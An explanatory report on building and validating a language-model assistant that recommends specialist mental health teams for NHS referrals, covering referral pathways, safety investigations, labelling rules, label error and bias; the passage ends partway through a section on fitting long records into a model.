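# Deploying a language-model triage assistant for NHS specialist referrals: validation, clinical oversight and local service knowledge

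## How the NHS sends referrals to specialist teams, and what a triage assistant would do

Most patients in England reach specialist care through a general practitioner (GP), who writes a referral to a hospital or community service. Before anyone in that service meets the patient, a clinician triages the referral. The clinician reads the referral and the patient's record, then decides whether to accept the patient, redirect the referral to another team or return it to the GP, and how urgently the patient needs to be seen. A triage assistant is software that recommends a specialist team from the same documents and leaves the decision to the clinician.

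Secondary (specialist) mental health services received between 370,000 and 470,000 new referrals in each month of 2023, according to NHS data cited in *Bespoke Large Language Models for Digital Triage Assistance in Mental Health Care* (Taylor, Kormilitzin and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes how mental health referral works and how it goes wrong, and presents an experimental assistant built from the records of Oxford Health NHS Foundation Trust.

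### One referral, from the GP to a specialist team

A GP might see a 22-year-old who has stopped going to work because they believe colleagues are poisoning the tea. The GP would suspect psychosis, a condition in which a person loses contact with reality, often through delusions or hallucinations. The GP's referral letter would describe the patient's difficulties and symptoms and any risk of self-harm, suicide or harm to others.

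The route a referral takes depends on the service. According to *Electronic patient record systems*, an August 2026 interim report by England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), the NHS Standard Contract requires GPs' outpatient referrals to go through the electronic referral service (e-RS), a web platform that NHS England supplies. Hospital staff find new referrals there in a digital worklist. Mental health referrals also come from emergency departments and social care professionals. The receiving mental health team generally enters or summarises the referral in the patient's electronic record.

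A clinician then reads the letter together with any earlier notes. If the trust has treated the patient before, the notes describe past diagnoses, treatments and hospital admissions. The clinician can accept the patient for assessment, send the referral to a more suitable specialist team, or reject it because the letter contains too little information or describes nothing that needs secondary care.

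The GP in this example could choose which team to write to. Community mental health teams each serve a geographical area and treat the whole range of mental illness. According to Taylor and colleagues, they care for 96% of patients who need specialist mental health care. Some trusts also run teams for particular groups, such as people with eating disorders or a first episode of psychosis. If the GP writes directly to the psychosis team, its clinicians may doubt that the patient is psychotic and forward the letter to the community team, which begins triage again. The community team may then decide that the psychosis team should have taken the patient.

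Clinicians call this referral bouncing. The psychosis team in the example may well be right. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that a bounce can be a legitimate clinical decision, but they criticise cases where several teams decline a patient in turn, each arguing that the problem is another team's responsibility, and nobody assesses the patient. The patient and the GP may not learn why.

Patients in this position are waiting for a triage decision, not an appointment. Critics call these queues "hidden waiting lists". Some patients deteriorate and turn to emergency services in a crisis.

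Hospital referrals also have hidden waits. When a GP asked a specialist for advice and the specialist later converted the request into a referral, the official waiting-time clock used to start only at the conversion. Under the new arrangements it starts when the request arrives, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Care*. Referrals can also disappear. HSSIB's *Electronic referrals for ongoing care* (2026), a second interim report from October, highlighted a function in e-RS that removes a referral from the worklist after 180 days without action. Its designers wanted to keep long worklists from slowing the service. HSSIB found incidents in which this function removed referrals before anyone had booked an appointment, without the hospital noticing, and others in which referrals vanished for unknown reasons.

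### Why triage needs local knowledge

Deciding which team should see the 22-year-old takes clinical judgement about whether the letter describes psychosis. It also takes local knowledge that isn't in medical textbooks, including whether the trust has a psychosis team, which patients that team accepts, and which community team covers the patient's address. Taylor and colleagues list both clinical expertise and knowledge of local service arrangements as requirements for triage.

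Sometimes no local team will accept a patient. HSSIB gives the example of paediatric services that would not accept patients over 16 where adult services would not accept patients under 18. A clinician who has worked in the area for years will probably recognise such a gap and telephone someone, but an equally good clinician who is new to the area may send the referral to a team that will return it. A language model trained only on general text has no better information about local services than the newcomer.

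### The elective single point of access

NHS England is changing how hospitals receive planned (elective) referrals. The change builds on advice and guidance, a service that lets a GP ask a specialist for written advice before, or instead of, making a referral. Advice and guidance began in 2015, and HSSIB cites a rise from 142,883 requests in April 2022 to 342,005 in March 2026.

Under an elective single point of access, all advice requests and planned referrals to a specialty, except for urgent suspected cancer, go to one digital entry point, where clinicians review each one and choose the next step. In the first version of its technical guidance, NHS England told providers to introduce the model by the start of October 2026, beginning with ten priority specialties. *Elective Single Point of Access clinical toolkit* (2026), a later notice from TRFT Library and Knowledge Service, an NHS library,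 describes the October requirement less strictly, as consultant-led review in ten specialties, which "in many cases" will involve a single point of access. The notice announced the first practical guide to the model from Getting It Right First Time, an NHS improvement programme. The guide covers gastroenterology and came out on 20 November, seven weeks after the deadline.

In April 2026 Amanda Doyle, NHS England's national director for primary care, sent GPs a letter, *Specialist advice and elective single point of access*, setting out what they should expect from the model. She promised action on routine referrals within five working days and on urgent ones within two, and said requests for advice should receive an answer within five. National officials later told HSSIB that such timeframes were aspirational. In May 2026 most advice requests received a first response within two working days,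 but around 15% waited longer than ten.

Doyle also wrote that a named consultant, a senior specialist whom the GP can identify, would respond to each request. Local arrangements for other staff to assess requests may continue or start by agreement, provided that a named consultant keeps oversight and accountability is clear. The technical guidance likewise describes review as consultant-led but "multi-professionally delivered". The person who reads the referral, and who would see an assistant's recommendation, may therefore not be the consultant accountable for the decision.

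GPs keep the right to refer. A GP who receives advice and still thinks the patient needs a specialist should, in Doyle's words, have "a clear route for referral". Doyle denied that there is a national target for diverting referrals from hospital. A figure of 25% in an earlier NHS document had alarmed GPs, but NHS England said it was an estimate of the share of patients a specialist could assess and support without an outpatient appointment. Healthcare Management's *Patient harm and delays found in advice and guidance investigation* called the letter a climb-down and noted that GPs were still reporting returned referrals.

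In practice, the right to refer is less secure than the letter implies. An amendment to the GP contract, in force since June 2026, requires practices to comply with local referral pathways "where clinically appropriate" before they refer, but no national publication defines that phrase. GPs told HSSIB that they felt bound to follow their local pathway, and the investigators saw some local pathways that had challenged the right to refer and may have removed it.

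Mental health services were already using the name "single point of access" for a different arrangement. Taylor and colleagues describe a common entry point, often within a community mental health team, where clinicians sort referrals for every kind of mental illness among several teams. The community team may also keep the patient itself. The elective version sits inside one specialty, such as gastroenterology, which has already been chosen when the referral arrives. The remaining decision is mostly between an appointment, a test and advice, though the referral can also be redirected to another service. Software that recommends a team therefore fits the mental health task closely and the elective task only in part.

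The response times in Doyle's letter may not apply to community mental health teams. Healthwatch (2025), the national patient body, noted that planned standards for keeping patients informed and supported through referral would cover only non-urgent elective pathways, and asked the NHS to extend them to mental health.

### What the safety investigators found

HSSIB opened its investigation in January 2026 and gathered evidence on advice and guidance between April and July. Its investigators heard from staff representing more than 100 general practices and from specialists and managers in most regions of England. They also interviewed patients and families, and searched national incident databases and coroners' reports. The investigation covered advice requests from general practice to acute hospitals, including those that pass through a single point of access, but did not cover community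 mental health triage.

Clinicians told HSSIB that most requests for advice helped patients, but the investigators also found cases of serious harm. In one, a man with epilepsy saw his GP after repeated seizures, and the GP asked a neurology service for advice. After a month without an answer, the GP sent an urgent referral, which went unanswered for more than six weeks. The man had a seizure at home and died after a cardiac arrest. The coroner noted several factors in his care, including the delayed responses.

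Another GP suspected that a patient had skin cancer and referred them several times through a pathway that required advice and guidance first. Each time, the specialists replied with advice based on a photograph. More than six months later, a specialist saw the patient and diagnosed melanoma, which had become more advanced by then. This account comes from the GP, not from a formal inquiry.

A third patient had blood in the urine. Urologists converted the GP's request for advice into an outpatient referral, but the hospital accidentally cancelled it and told neither the GP nor the patient. Six months later the patient sought help again, and doctors found endometrial cancer that required major surgery.

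HSSIB could not work out how common such harm is. For 2023 to 2025, its searches found three relevant reports in a database of serious incidents and 25 in the national system for patient safety events, one of which recorded severe physical harm. GPs made more than 8.5 million advice requests in the same period. That is roughly three reported incidents per million requests, which is far too low because clinicians described many more incidents than the databases hold and general practice under-reports them.

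HSSIB studied people, local rules and the software that carries referrals. It found that no provider it spoke to could show that its use of e-RS complied with DCB0160, the NHS safety standard for organisations that deploy health software. HSSIB tested no triage assistant, so the investigation is not evidence about AI. Its three cases are still useful to anyone planning an assistant, because HSSIB attributes none of them to a referral that went to the wrong team. Even a perfect recommendation of a team would not have fixed these failures. The neurologists were the right people to ask but did not answer in time. The skin specialists received the referrals but did not see the patient. The urology referral was lost in administration.

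HSSIB recommended completing a rapid evaluation of advice and guidance before expanding it further. In a reply dated 26 October 2026, which HSSIB published, NHS England and the Department of Health and Social Care recognised the risks but did not offer to pause the expansion. They described an external evaluation of safety, waiting times, clinical oversight and accountability, with interim findings due in December 2026 and a final report in summer 2027. The start date for the ten specialties had already passed when they replied, so the evaluation will run alongside the expansion. A news search in early December found no published interim findings.

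### Who decides whether a specialist sees the patient

Much of the disagreement over these changes is about whether the GP or the specialist makes the final decision. GPs who had asked for an assessment but received advice described the process to HSSIB as "gatekeeping". They had referred patients because they had reached the limit of their own competence, but the patients were sent back and the GPs were again responsible for their care. Several specialists believed that they should choose between assessment and advice.

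The British Medical Association's GP committee for England, which negotiates on behalf of GPs, supports voluntary advice and guidance but argues that a compulsory version is dangerous by design, because it adds a step before diagnosis and removes the GP's discretion to bypass poor advice (GPCE, 2026). It encourages practices to object formally when a hospital returns a referral as advice. In the qualitative study that BJGP Life's *Episode 247* (2026) discusses, primary care clinicians used advice and guidance when they could expect a prompt, good answer, though they too worried about work moving from hospitals to general practice.

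Specialists complain mainly about time and information. In a June 2026 survey by the Royal College of Physicians, 47% of the physicians who give such advice had no time for it in their job plans, and 89% had received no formal training. Seventy per cent sometimes or often received requests they thought unsuitable for the route, including some for patients who needed urgent treatment. Clinicians told HSSIB that replying to a well-written request may take about ten minutes. Specialists often reply without access to the patient's full history.

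NHS England replies that long waits under the existing system also harm people, and that a single route with clear standards should reduce the variation that GPs object to. At Northumbria Healthcare NHS Foundation Trust, the wait for a first routine outpatient appointment was typically four to six months before the trust centralised its referrals, according to NHS Providers. HSSIB did not examine the risks of keeping the existing system, so its report does not show whether the new model is safer. Its findings only partly support GPCE's claim about design. HSSIB traced the harm to the way local services had introduced, connected and monitored advice and guidance, and it found that clinicians were content where general practice and hospitals had planned the service together.

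### What a triage assistant would do

For the 22-year-old's referral, an assistant would read the GP's letter and any earlier notes and recommend a team, perhaps with the passages that support its choice. The clinician would check the recommendation against the record and decide. Taylor and colleagues stress that they do not propose to automate triage. They hope an assistant would reduce the reading and make the reasons for a decision easier to show, and if it named the team most likely to accept the patient, fewer patients might be turned away by the first team they are sent to. They have not tested any of this with clinicians at work.

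Triage involves judging how urgent a referral is as well as choosing a team. An assistant could send the 22-year-old to the right team without flagging that the patient needs to be seen tomorrow. A service that wants help with urgency has to build and test for it separately.

Returning a referral means that no specialist will assess the patient for now, so GPs would currently have reason to see software that recommends this as a gatekeeper. The Oxford researchers left rejection out of their model for a related reason, the risk that it would learn to reject referrals by default.

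A referral triage assistant also differs from the AI triage that the government announced for the NHS App in July 2026. The app's tool will assess a person's symptoms and direct them to a GP, a pharmacy or an accident and emergency department (Stan, 2026, *NHS App gets AI triage in GBP 10bn tech overhaul*). The government expects it to reach 200,000 patients in its first year and every user by April 2028. It advises patients, usually before any referral exists, whereas a referral triage assistant advises a clinician who has a referral and a record to check it against. Evidence that one of these tools is safe therefore does not show that the other is.

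The software uses a language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict words, either the next word in a passage or one that its developers have hidden. Training also produces numerical representations of text that developers can use for other tasks. The model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so a long term such as "antipsychotic" may become several tokens. Every model can take in only a limited number of tokens at once, which matters because records vary widely in length. In the Oxford data, the notes for a single referral ran from about 300 to 50,000 tokens.

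A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed list of categories. Developers can turn a language model into a classifier by adding a small final component that gives each category a probability. The category with the highest probability becomes the recommendation. The Oxford model works this way, with five specialist teams as its categories. Unless its developers add a way to abstain, such a classifier assigns every patient to one of its teams, even a patient who belongs with none of them.

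Studies repeatedly use three measures of such a program's performance. In a hypothetical set of 100 referrals, ten belong with the psychosis team. The program recommends that team for twelve patients, and eight of those recommendations are correct.

- Precision is the share of the program's recommendations for a team that are right: 8 out of 12, or 0.67.
- Recall is the share of that team's patients whom the program finds: 8 out of 10, or 0.80.
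- F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), here 0.73.

The harmonic mean stays low if either precision or recall is low, so a program cannot get a high F1 by recommending the psychosis team for everybody. But F1 weights the two equally, and the errors behind them have different consequences. In the example, four patients go to a psychosis team that will probably redirect them, and two who need that team go elsewhere and may start treatment late. Simple accuracy hides both problems. The program is right about whether a referral belongs with the psychosis team 94 times out of 100, but a program that never recommended the team would be right 90 times.

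## Deciding what the model should predict

Accuracy, precision and recall compare a program's recommendation with a correct answer. For a past referral, somebody has to decide what the correct answer was and how to find it in the records. During training, the model learns to reproduce this answer, which is called the target label. The same patient could have three different labels, depending on whether the label is the team that accepted the patient, the team that a panel of clinicians would have chosen, or the team most likely to help.

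Choosing what the model should predict is a clinical decision, even though an analyst may implement it in a few lines of database code, because it determines which past decisions count as right. The Oxford study is a useful example because it explains how this choice was made and what was left out.

### The Oxford records and the 14-day rule

Oxford Health provides specialist mental health care for about 1.2 million people in Oxfordshire and Buckinghamshire. Taylor and colleagues had access to de-identified records of about 200,000 of its patients, with around 8 million clinical notes written over more than a decade. The record system also has structured fields, where staff enter a date or pick an option. These include the referral date, whether the team accepted the referral, and the discharge date.

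The researchers could not rely on the accept and reject fields as labels because teams filled them in differently. Staff who turned a referral down often entered a discharge date instead of a rejection. A discharge date could therefore mean that a team had refused a patient or that it had finished treating them, and an outsider could not tell which from the database. Staff did record referral dates reliably.

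The researchers worked with clinicians at the trust to devise a rule that avoids the unreliable fields. *Efficient Large Language Models for the NHS and Psychiatry* (Taylor, 2024), the lead author's doctoral thesis, states the rule most clearly. A referral counts as rejected by the team if it closed within 14 days, and as accepted if it was still open after that. The researchers dropped referrals made in the 14 days before they extracted the data, because the outcomes were still unknown.

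To support the rule, Taylor and colleagues plotted how long referrals stayed open. A large proportion closed on the day they arrived, and there was a slight peak at around 14 days. The same-day closures fit the rule well, because a team can hardly assess and treat a patient in a day. The peak is harder to interpret. It suggests that something happens to referrals at about two weeks, but it also means that many closed near the cut-off, where a delay of a day or two changes the label. A trust that adopts the rule should recalculate its labels with cut-offs of 7, 21 and 28 days and count how many change.

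The rule mislabels two kinds of referral. Suppose the psychosis team receives the letter about the 22-year-old on 1 March, leaves it undecided for two weeks and forwards it to the community team on 18 March. The referral was still open on day 15, so the rule counts it as accepted, even though the psychosis team turned the patient away. Now suppose a perinatal team, which treats mental illness during pregnancy and after birth, sees a new mother within three days, changes her medication and discharges her to her GP on day 10. The rule counts her referral as refused because it was closed by day 15.

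The researchers trained the model only on referrals that counted as accepted, so these mistakes affect the training data differently. A referral that a team refused late is included with the wrong label. A referral that led to quick, successful treatment is left out, so patients whom a team helped briefly are underrepresented compared with those who stayed for months.

A referral that is still open on day 15 has not necessarily been accepted. NHS Providers reported that in October 2025 adults had waited a median of 65 days from referral to their second contact with community mental health services. Many of those patients had presumably been through triage by day 15, but others may still have been waiting for a decision, and the rule does not distinguish between them. NHS England's national figures had the same ambiguity. Its *Mental Health Services Monthly Statistics, Performance April 2026*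 (2026) renamed the measure "people in contact with services" to "people with an open referral" because some of them had not yet had any contact. There were 2.26 million people with an open referral at the end of that April.

The Oxford paper also justifies the rule slightly differently. Taylor and colleagues write that if nobody enters a note in the 14 days after a referral, it is reasonable to assume that the team has not accepted the patient. This tests for activity, whereas the test in the thesis is whether the referral has been closed. If a patient is on a hidden waiting list, with a referral that stays open for weeks while nobody writes anything, the closure test counts them as accepted and the activity test counts them as refused. An assistant is supposed to help these patients, so a service has to choose between the tests deliberately.

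The training examples should contain only the referral and any earlier notes, because a triage assistant will have nothing else to read. Notes written after a team takes a patient on will often reveal which team it is, so a model that reads them is recognising a decision already made. Taylor and colleagues describe each training example as a referral together with the notes from the episode of care that followed, up to discharge. In the thesis, however, Taylor describes the notes as ending on the date of referral, so that the model sees only what existed before a clinician's decision. *Developing Healthcare Language Model Embedding Spaces* (Taylor, Schofield and colleagues, 2024) uses the same Oxford records for a task that explicitly allows later notes, in which the model is given one clinical note picked at random and must name the team it belongs to. That is a reasonable test of how well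 a model handles clinical language, but in triage the later notes don't yet exist.

### Which teams the model can recommend

The Oxford researchers first set out to model a single point of access but settled on five specialist teams found in adult mental health services across the UK: eating disorders, intellectual disability, older adults (including memory and dementia services), early intervention in psychosis, and perinatal psychiatry.

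The researchers left out the general community mental health teams because these teams both treat patients and sort referrals for others, so acceptance by one of them could mean different things. When the researchers included these teams in validation, the teams seemed to be randomly accepting patients whom specialist teams had taken on.

The researchers also excluded crisis teams, which see people within hours and accept them whatever the diagnosis, so their referrals follow different criteria from those of other teams. They excluded research-led clinics, which most trusts do not have, and teams that do not assess and treat patients in the community, such as psychiatric liaison teams in general hospitals.

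The last exclusion was the "reject" class, which Taylor and colleagues left out because they feared the model would learn to refuse by default. Their concern is reasonable, because a team may refuse a referral when the letter lacks detail, the patient lives outside its area, or the team is full, and these refusals have little in common for a model to learn from. If refusals are also frequent, a model that is unsure can score well by answering "reject". The researchers also wanted clinicians to see why the model had matched a patient with a particular team, and a default refusal would not give them such a reason.

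These exclusions make the labels cleaner, but they leave most of triage outside the model's task. The model can be used only after someone has decided that the patient needs secondary care, is not in crisis and does not belong with one of the general community teams, which treat the great majority of patients. A clinician at a single point of access makes all of these decisions. Some of the remaining cases are also easy. Older adults' teams, which usually take people over 65, were over-represented in the data, and date of birth alone probably settles many of those cases.

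A service that wants to cover more of the task could add an answer meaning "a clinician should sort this without a recommendation" instead of a "reject" class. It would train the model to give this answer for crises, letters with too little detail and patients who fit none of the teams. These referrals would go to a person, and nobody would be refused because of the model's answer. The service would still need labelled examples of each situation, which the 14-day rule cannot supply.

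The Oxford target also leaves out what has already happened to a referral. Taylor notes that if a clinician disagrees with the recommendation and passes the patient on, the next team gives the model the same clinical history and gets the same output. Even if the psychosis team has just declined the 22-year-old, the model will recommend that team again. Adding earlier refusals to the input would help only if staff recorded their reasons.

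### What a transfer between teams means

Taylor tabulated where referrals went within 30 days of reaching their first team. The pattern does not support correcting the labels by assuming that the first choice was wrong whenever a team passed a patient on.

| Team that first received the referral | Probability that the next referral was to the same team | Probability that it was to a community mental health team |
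|---|---|---|
| Older adults | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Eating disorders | 0.79 | 0.06 |
| Intellectual disability | 0.66 | 0.29 |
| Perinatal psychiatry | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Early intervention in psychosis | 0.43 | 0.47 |

Smaller flows to other teams make up part of the remainder. Taylor reads the "same team" column as referrals that stayed where they were. The thesis's text and table differ on the psychosis row. The text gives 0.43 as the probability of a transfer to a crisis team, but the table has no column for crisis teams and lists 0.43 under the psychosis team itself. Both give 0.47 for transfers to community teams.

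Older adults' teams kept nearly all their referrals, as expected for a service with a simple age criterion. The psychosis team sent almost half of its referrals to community teams, while community teams sent about 9% of theirs to the psychosis team. This may be because GPs over-refer for suspected psychosis, the psychosis team has a high threshold, or both.

Taylor and colleagues say they cannot tell from the record whether a team passed on a referral for a sound clinical reason, because it had come to the wrong place (a community team in the wrong area, for instance), or for reasons nobody can reconstruct. For example, three transfers from the psychosis team to a community team could produce the same database entries. One patient has severe anxiety with no delusions, so the transfer is right. Another has clear delusions, but the triaging clinician missed the paragraph that described them,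 so the transfer is a mistake. The only reason recorded for the third is "not suitable for this service".

A trust can estimate how common each kind is by asking clinicians to read a random sample of transfers, perhaps 100 for each pair of teams that exchange many patients. It can also start recording a reason for every transfer, chosen from a short fixed list. This will improve the labels collected from then on, but it will not correct the old ones.

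### Other possible targets

The easiest improvement is a stricter test of acceptance. For waiting-time statistics, NHS England's *Implementation of referral spells using MHSDS data* counts an adult's wait for community mental health care as fully over only when the service has recorded a contact, a baseline outcome measure, a coded assessment, and either a care plan or a coded intervention. A team that has done all this has clearly accepted the patient. The patient still waiting on day 15 would no longer count as accepted, and the new mother discharged on day 10 would count if her team recorded all four items. The weakness of this test is missing data, because notes from ten years ago are unlikely to contain all these codes, and a busy team that treats patients but codes poorly would seem to accept hardly anyone.

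A looser version requires only one attended contact. NHS Digital's *Quick guide to submitting early intervention in psychosis (EIP) waiting times* defines a psychosis team's caseload as its open, unrejected referrals with at least one attended contact. Even a definition this simple can be coded incorrectly. In August 2026 NHS England disclosed that its calculation had counted some referrals more than once, inflating the caseload for March 2025 by around 23%.

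National statistics also offer another way to handle bounced referrals. The Oxford researchers treated every referral as a separate case, whereas NHS England's *Mental Health Services Monthly Statistics, Performance July 2025* describes "referral spells", which join a patient's referrals to one provider if they are open at the same time or if the next one opens within five days of the last one ending. Suppose the psychosis team closes the 22-year-old's referral on day 3 and the community team opens one on day 4. In the Oxford data, the first referral counts as refused and the second belongs to an excluded team, so the patient is left out of the training set. A spell would join the two referrals, and the label could be the team that ended up providing care. But some patients need more than one team. A woman who develops psychosis after giving birth may need both the perinatal team and the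 psychosis team, and a classifier that can choose only one will miss the other. A service with many such patients should allow more than one label.

All of these targets still depend on what teams did, but a panel of local clinicians can judge what the teams should have done. Each member reads the original referral and earlier notes without knowing which team accepted the patient, then names a team or answers "no team" or "not enough information". Disagreement within the panel shows which referrals have no single defensible label. Taylor and colleagues had no such judgements and say that future work will need to compare the system with clinical practice.

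The main obstacle to having a panel label every referral is time. The Oxford team trained most versions of its model on 17,629 referrals. At ten minutes each, a panel of three would need about 8,800 clinician-hours to label them all, but only 250 to label a test set of 500. *CLARITY* (Shaposhnikov, Nesterov and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar compromise on a larger scale. Its system, built in Russia, questions patients and routes them to specialists. It completed more than 55,000 dialogues in two months, and experts annotated 2,500 of them for validation. Panels also have blind spots, because clinicians who have worked under the same local thresholds for years may think of them as clinical facts.

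Another option is to predict which team will be treating the patient six or twelve months later. By then clinicians have met the patient and found many early mistakes. *Tracking the 3-year trajectory of referrals to an early psychosis intervention service* (2024) followed 576 referrals. The service accepted 300 and declined 221, and 88% of the people it declined had a recorded referral to community mental health services during follow-up. A label based on later care would assign most of the declined people to a community team.

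The same study shows why that might still be the wrong lesson. Of the patients it declined, the service turned away 47% because it found no evidence of psychosis and 48% because their psychosis had gone untreated for too long. The second group had the illness the service was meant to treat but fell outside its criteria. A model trained to predict acceptance or later care would learn to direct people with long-untreated psychosis elsewhere. Its predictions would accurately reflect which services currently accept these patients, but not what care they need. Records of later care also miss people who gave up, moved away or died, and triage may have served these people worst.

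The most ambitious target is the patient's need, or the team that would have produced the best outcome. Patients who need a service are not always admitted to it. *Delays and disparities in access to secure psychiatric services in England* (Leonard, Bowden and colleagues, 2026) cites a study from two decades earlier of 418 assessments for medium-secure psychiatric care. About 20% of the people whom assessors judged to need that level of security did not get a place. Finding this required an assessment of need separate from the admission decision, which routine records rarely contain. Outcomes are also hard to use as a target, because the record shows only how a patient fared with the care they received, not how they would have fared with another team. If the psychosis team's patients recover more slowly than the community team's, the most likely explanation is that they were more ill to begin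 with. Separating the effect of the team from the severity of the illness needs a controlled trial or a careful statistical design, and either is a large research project.

### Learning from past exclusion

The main objection to using past acceptance as the label is that the model will reproduce past exclusions. Taylor and colleagues raise this objection to a possible successor to their model, in which a separate program for each team would learn to accept or reject referrals. If a team had disproportionately refused certain kinds of patients, the combined system would begin to do the same.

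In several services, acceptance varies with more than diagnosis. Leonard and colleagues analysed 1,356 referrals to secure psychiatric services, which treat people whose illness puts others at serious risk. The services accepted 48%. After adjustment for other recorded factors, the odds of acceptance for women were 0.59 times those for men. If services accepted half of a group of men, at that ratio they would accept about 37% of otherwise similar women. Services were more likely to accept people with severe mental illness than people with a personality disorder, and practice varied substantially between sites. The urgency of the referral made no significant difference.

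Similar patterns appear in other settings. *Referral patterns to outpatient child and adolescent mental health services* (2021) found that the odds of rejection for children in foster or residential care were about two and a half times those for children living with their parents, after adjusting for diagnosis, self-harm and other factors. *Evaluating referrals to three urban specialist mental health services* (2025) examined services for homeless people and found that accepted patients were more likely to be known already to a community team and less likely to use alcohol. That study compared raw proportions, so other differences between the groups may explain the result.

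None of this proves that the decisions were unfair. A secure unit may decline a woman because it has no suitable bed, or because her risk is lower in ways the data did not capture. Not every service shows a clear disparity, either. Leonard and colleagues found no clear overall effect of ethnicity, though almost a quarter of their records did not state it. *Ethnicity and equity of access to a tier 4 national tic service* (2026) also found no significant ethnic difference in rejections. But 43% of the children rejected at first referral lacked the required involvement of a local mental health team. The paper suggests that this neutral-sounding requirement may be harder for children from minority ethnic backgrounds to meet. A model would learn the requirement whether or not it is fair.

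Leaving out the "reject" class, as the Oxford researchers did, only partly deals with the problem. If a psychosis team has quietly turned away people who drink heavily, its accepted patients, the only ones in the training data, will mostly be people who drink little. A letter that describes both delusions and heavy drinking will then look less like that team's usual referrals, and the model may be more likely to suggest another team. The refusals that caused this are not in the dataset, so anyone who checks only the accepted referrals will find nothing wrong. The Oxford researchers could not have looked for such patterns by patient group, because Taylor had no data on age, sex, ethnicity or social circumstances for these referrals.

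One argument for training on acceptance is that it is the only label available for tens of thousands of referrals. Training without expert annotation was one of the Oxford team's stated requirements, and the panel arithmetic above shows why. Also, if the aim is to stop patients from being passed between teams, the model should predict which team will take the patient, because recommending a team with unfairly strict criteria only adds another rejected referral.

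The large number of recorded acceptance decisions justifies using them to train the model, but not to evaluate it. A model benefits from many examples and can learn a good deal from imperfect labels, whereas a test needs only a few hundred referrals, which a panel can label. A service can therefore reasonably train on acceptance, provided that it tests against independent clinical judgement, includes refused patients in the test set, and describes the output as the team likely to accept the patient. To call the output "the right team", it also needs evidence about what patients need.

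### How wrong labels distort a score

Independent judgement is worth obtaining even when nearly all the labels are correct. Suppose that 95% of the labels on 10,000 past referrals are right, and that a model chooses the team that is actually correct 97% of the time, with errors unrelated to those in the labels.

The model and the label are both right, and so agree, for 9,215 referrals (0.97 × 0.95 × 10,000). For another 485, the model is right and the label is wrong, but the test counts these as model errors. The model is wrong and the label is right for 285, and both are wrong for the last 15, occasionally with the same wrong team. The model's measured accuracy is therefore about 92%, five points below its true accuracy, and more than half of its apparent errors are label errors.

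A second model could learn the errors in the labels if they follow a pattern. For example, one slow team might regularly leave referrals open past day 14 before refusing them, so that the 14-day rule wrongly counts hundreds of them as accepted. Suppose this model reproduces all 500 wrong labels and predicts 97% of the other 9,500 referrals correctly.

| | Truly right | Agrees with the labels |
|---|---|---|
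| Model with independent errors | 97% | 92% |
| Model that copies the labels' errors | 92% | 97% |

A trust that chose between these models by their test scores would buy the worse one. The Oxford model's reported 98% accuracy is this kind of score because it measures agreement with the 14-day rule.

The review needs a random sample of all referrals. Clinicians who review only the disagreements between model and label will find many wrong labels but miss every error the model has copied, because the model and label agree in those cases. If a panel reads 300 referrals and finds 15 wrong labels, the estimated error rate is 5%, with a plausible range of roughly 3% to 8%. The panel should also note which teams and which kinds of patients the wrong labels involve, since errors concentrated in one group are much more dangerous than the same number scattered at random.

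### Local facts to collect, and who should sign off the label

Before anyone writes the code for the label, the service needs a dated record of how its teams have worked over the whole period that the training data covers. The people who know this are mostly clinicians, team administrators and the staff who maintain the record system. They should supply at least the following:

- **Catchments.** Which postcodes or GP practices each team has served, and from when until when. Boundaries move: in April 2026 the area of the Frimley integrated care board, a body that plans local NHS services, was divided among three boards, and NHS England assigned about 59% of its population to the new Thames Valley board. Team catchments may or may not have followed.
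- **Age limits.** The stated limits, how strictly each team applies them, and what happens to patients who fall between services at 16 to 18 or around 65.
- **Acceptance criteria.** The written criteria and the unwritten ones, such as a limit on how long psychosis has gone untreated or a requirement that a local team is already involved.
- **Openings, closures and mergers.** These include temporary pauses, changes of name and changes of address. Taylor found that the Oxford model sometimes gave most weight to building names containing words such as "memory", a clue that becomes useless or misleading when a clinic moves.
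- **Recording habits.** How each team enters a refusal, a transfer and a discharge, and when its habits or its software changed.
- **Routine transfers.** Which movements between teams are part of the normal pathway, so that nobody mistakes them for bouncing.
- **The date the assistant goes live.** From then on its recommendations will influence who accepts whom, and later labels will partly reflect the assistant's own advice.

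The clinical lead of each team should confirm the facts about that team and read a sample of its labelled referrals. The leads of the community and crisis teams should do the same even if the model cannot recommend their teams, because they will receive many of the patients it sends to the wrong team. An analyst who knows the record system should confirm that the code does what the clinicians agreed. A GP and a patient representative should see the list of exclusions, because GPs and patients have to deal with the consequences of a refusal.

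Final approval should rest with a senior clinician with authority over all the teams, such as the service's clinical director. A team lead is poorly placed to judge whether their own team's threshold is fair, and Taylor and colleagues describe teams applying referral criteria in their own interest rather than the patient's. The document the director signs should state the definition of the label, its estimated error rate, the patients it leaves out and the date of the next review. That review should happen earlier after a closure, a new age limit or a redrawn catchment.

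## Choosing a model and giving it the record and the local service rules

Once a service has defined its target label and collected its local facts, it can build an assistant in two main ways. It can train a small classifier on its own past referrals, as the Oxford researchers did. Or it can use a general language model, which writes text in reply to instructions, and send it each referral with a written directory of local teams and their criteria. The instructions, directory and referral make up the prompt.

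| | Classifier trained on local records | General model with a directory |
|---|---|---|
| Where local knowledge sits | In the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts | In a document that staff can read and correct |
| Work when a team changes | Relabel old examples or collect new ones, retrain, retest | Edit the entry, retest |
| Output | A probability for each team, sometimes with highlighted text | A written answer, which can include a ranking, quotations and reasons |
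| Where patient data goes | Thousands of past records to the training machine, then each new referral to the machine that runs the classifier | Each new referral to the machine that runs the model |
| Typical failure | Repeats an old rule with high confidence | Overlooks a rule in the directory, or names a team that doesn't exist |

### How the Oxford classifier reads a long record

The Oxford classifier uses RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with about 125 million weights. RoBERTa can take in only 512 tokens at once, because it compares every token with every other and the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. A text of 4,096 tokens, eight times as long, would need 64 times as many. Half of the Oxford referral episodes had more than 1,323 tokens, and a tenth had more than 11,427.

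Taylor and colleagues compared three ways around this limit. In each, the newest notes came first, as they usually do on a clinician's screen.

One method is a vote, in which the classifier reads up to 512 tokens of each document separately, picks a team for it, and recommends the team it picked most often. Few documents lose any text this way, since 90% had 388 tokens or fewer. But every document counts equally, so ten notes about appointments can outweigh the one assessment that describes a patient's delusions.

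Another method joins the documents into a single text and discards whatever exceeds the limit. With RoBERTa, this removes part of most records. The researchers also tried Clinical-Longformer, an existing model trained on clinical notes. It can take up to 4,096 tokens because it makes fewer comparisons between tokens.

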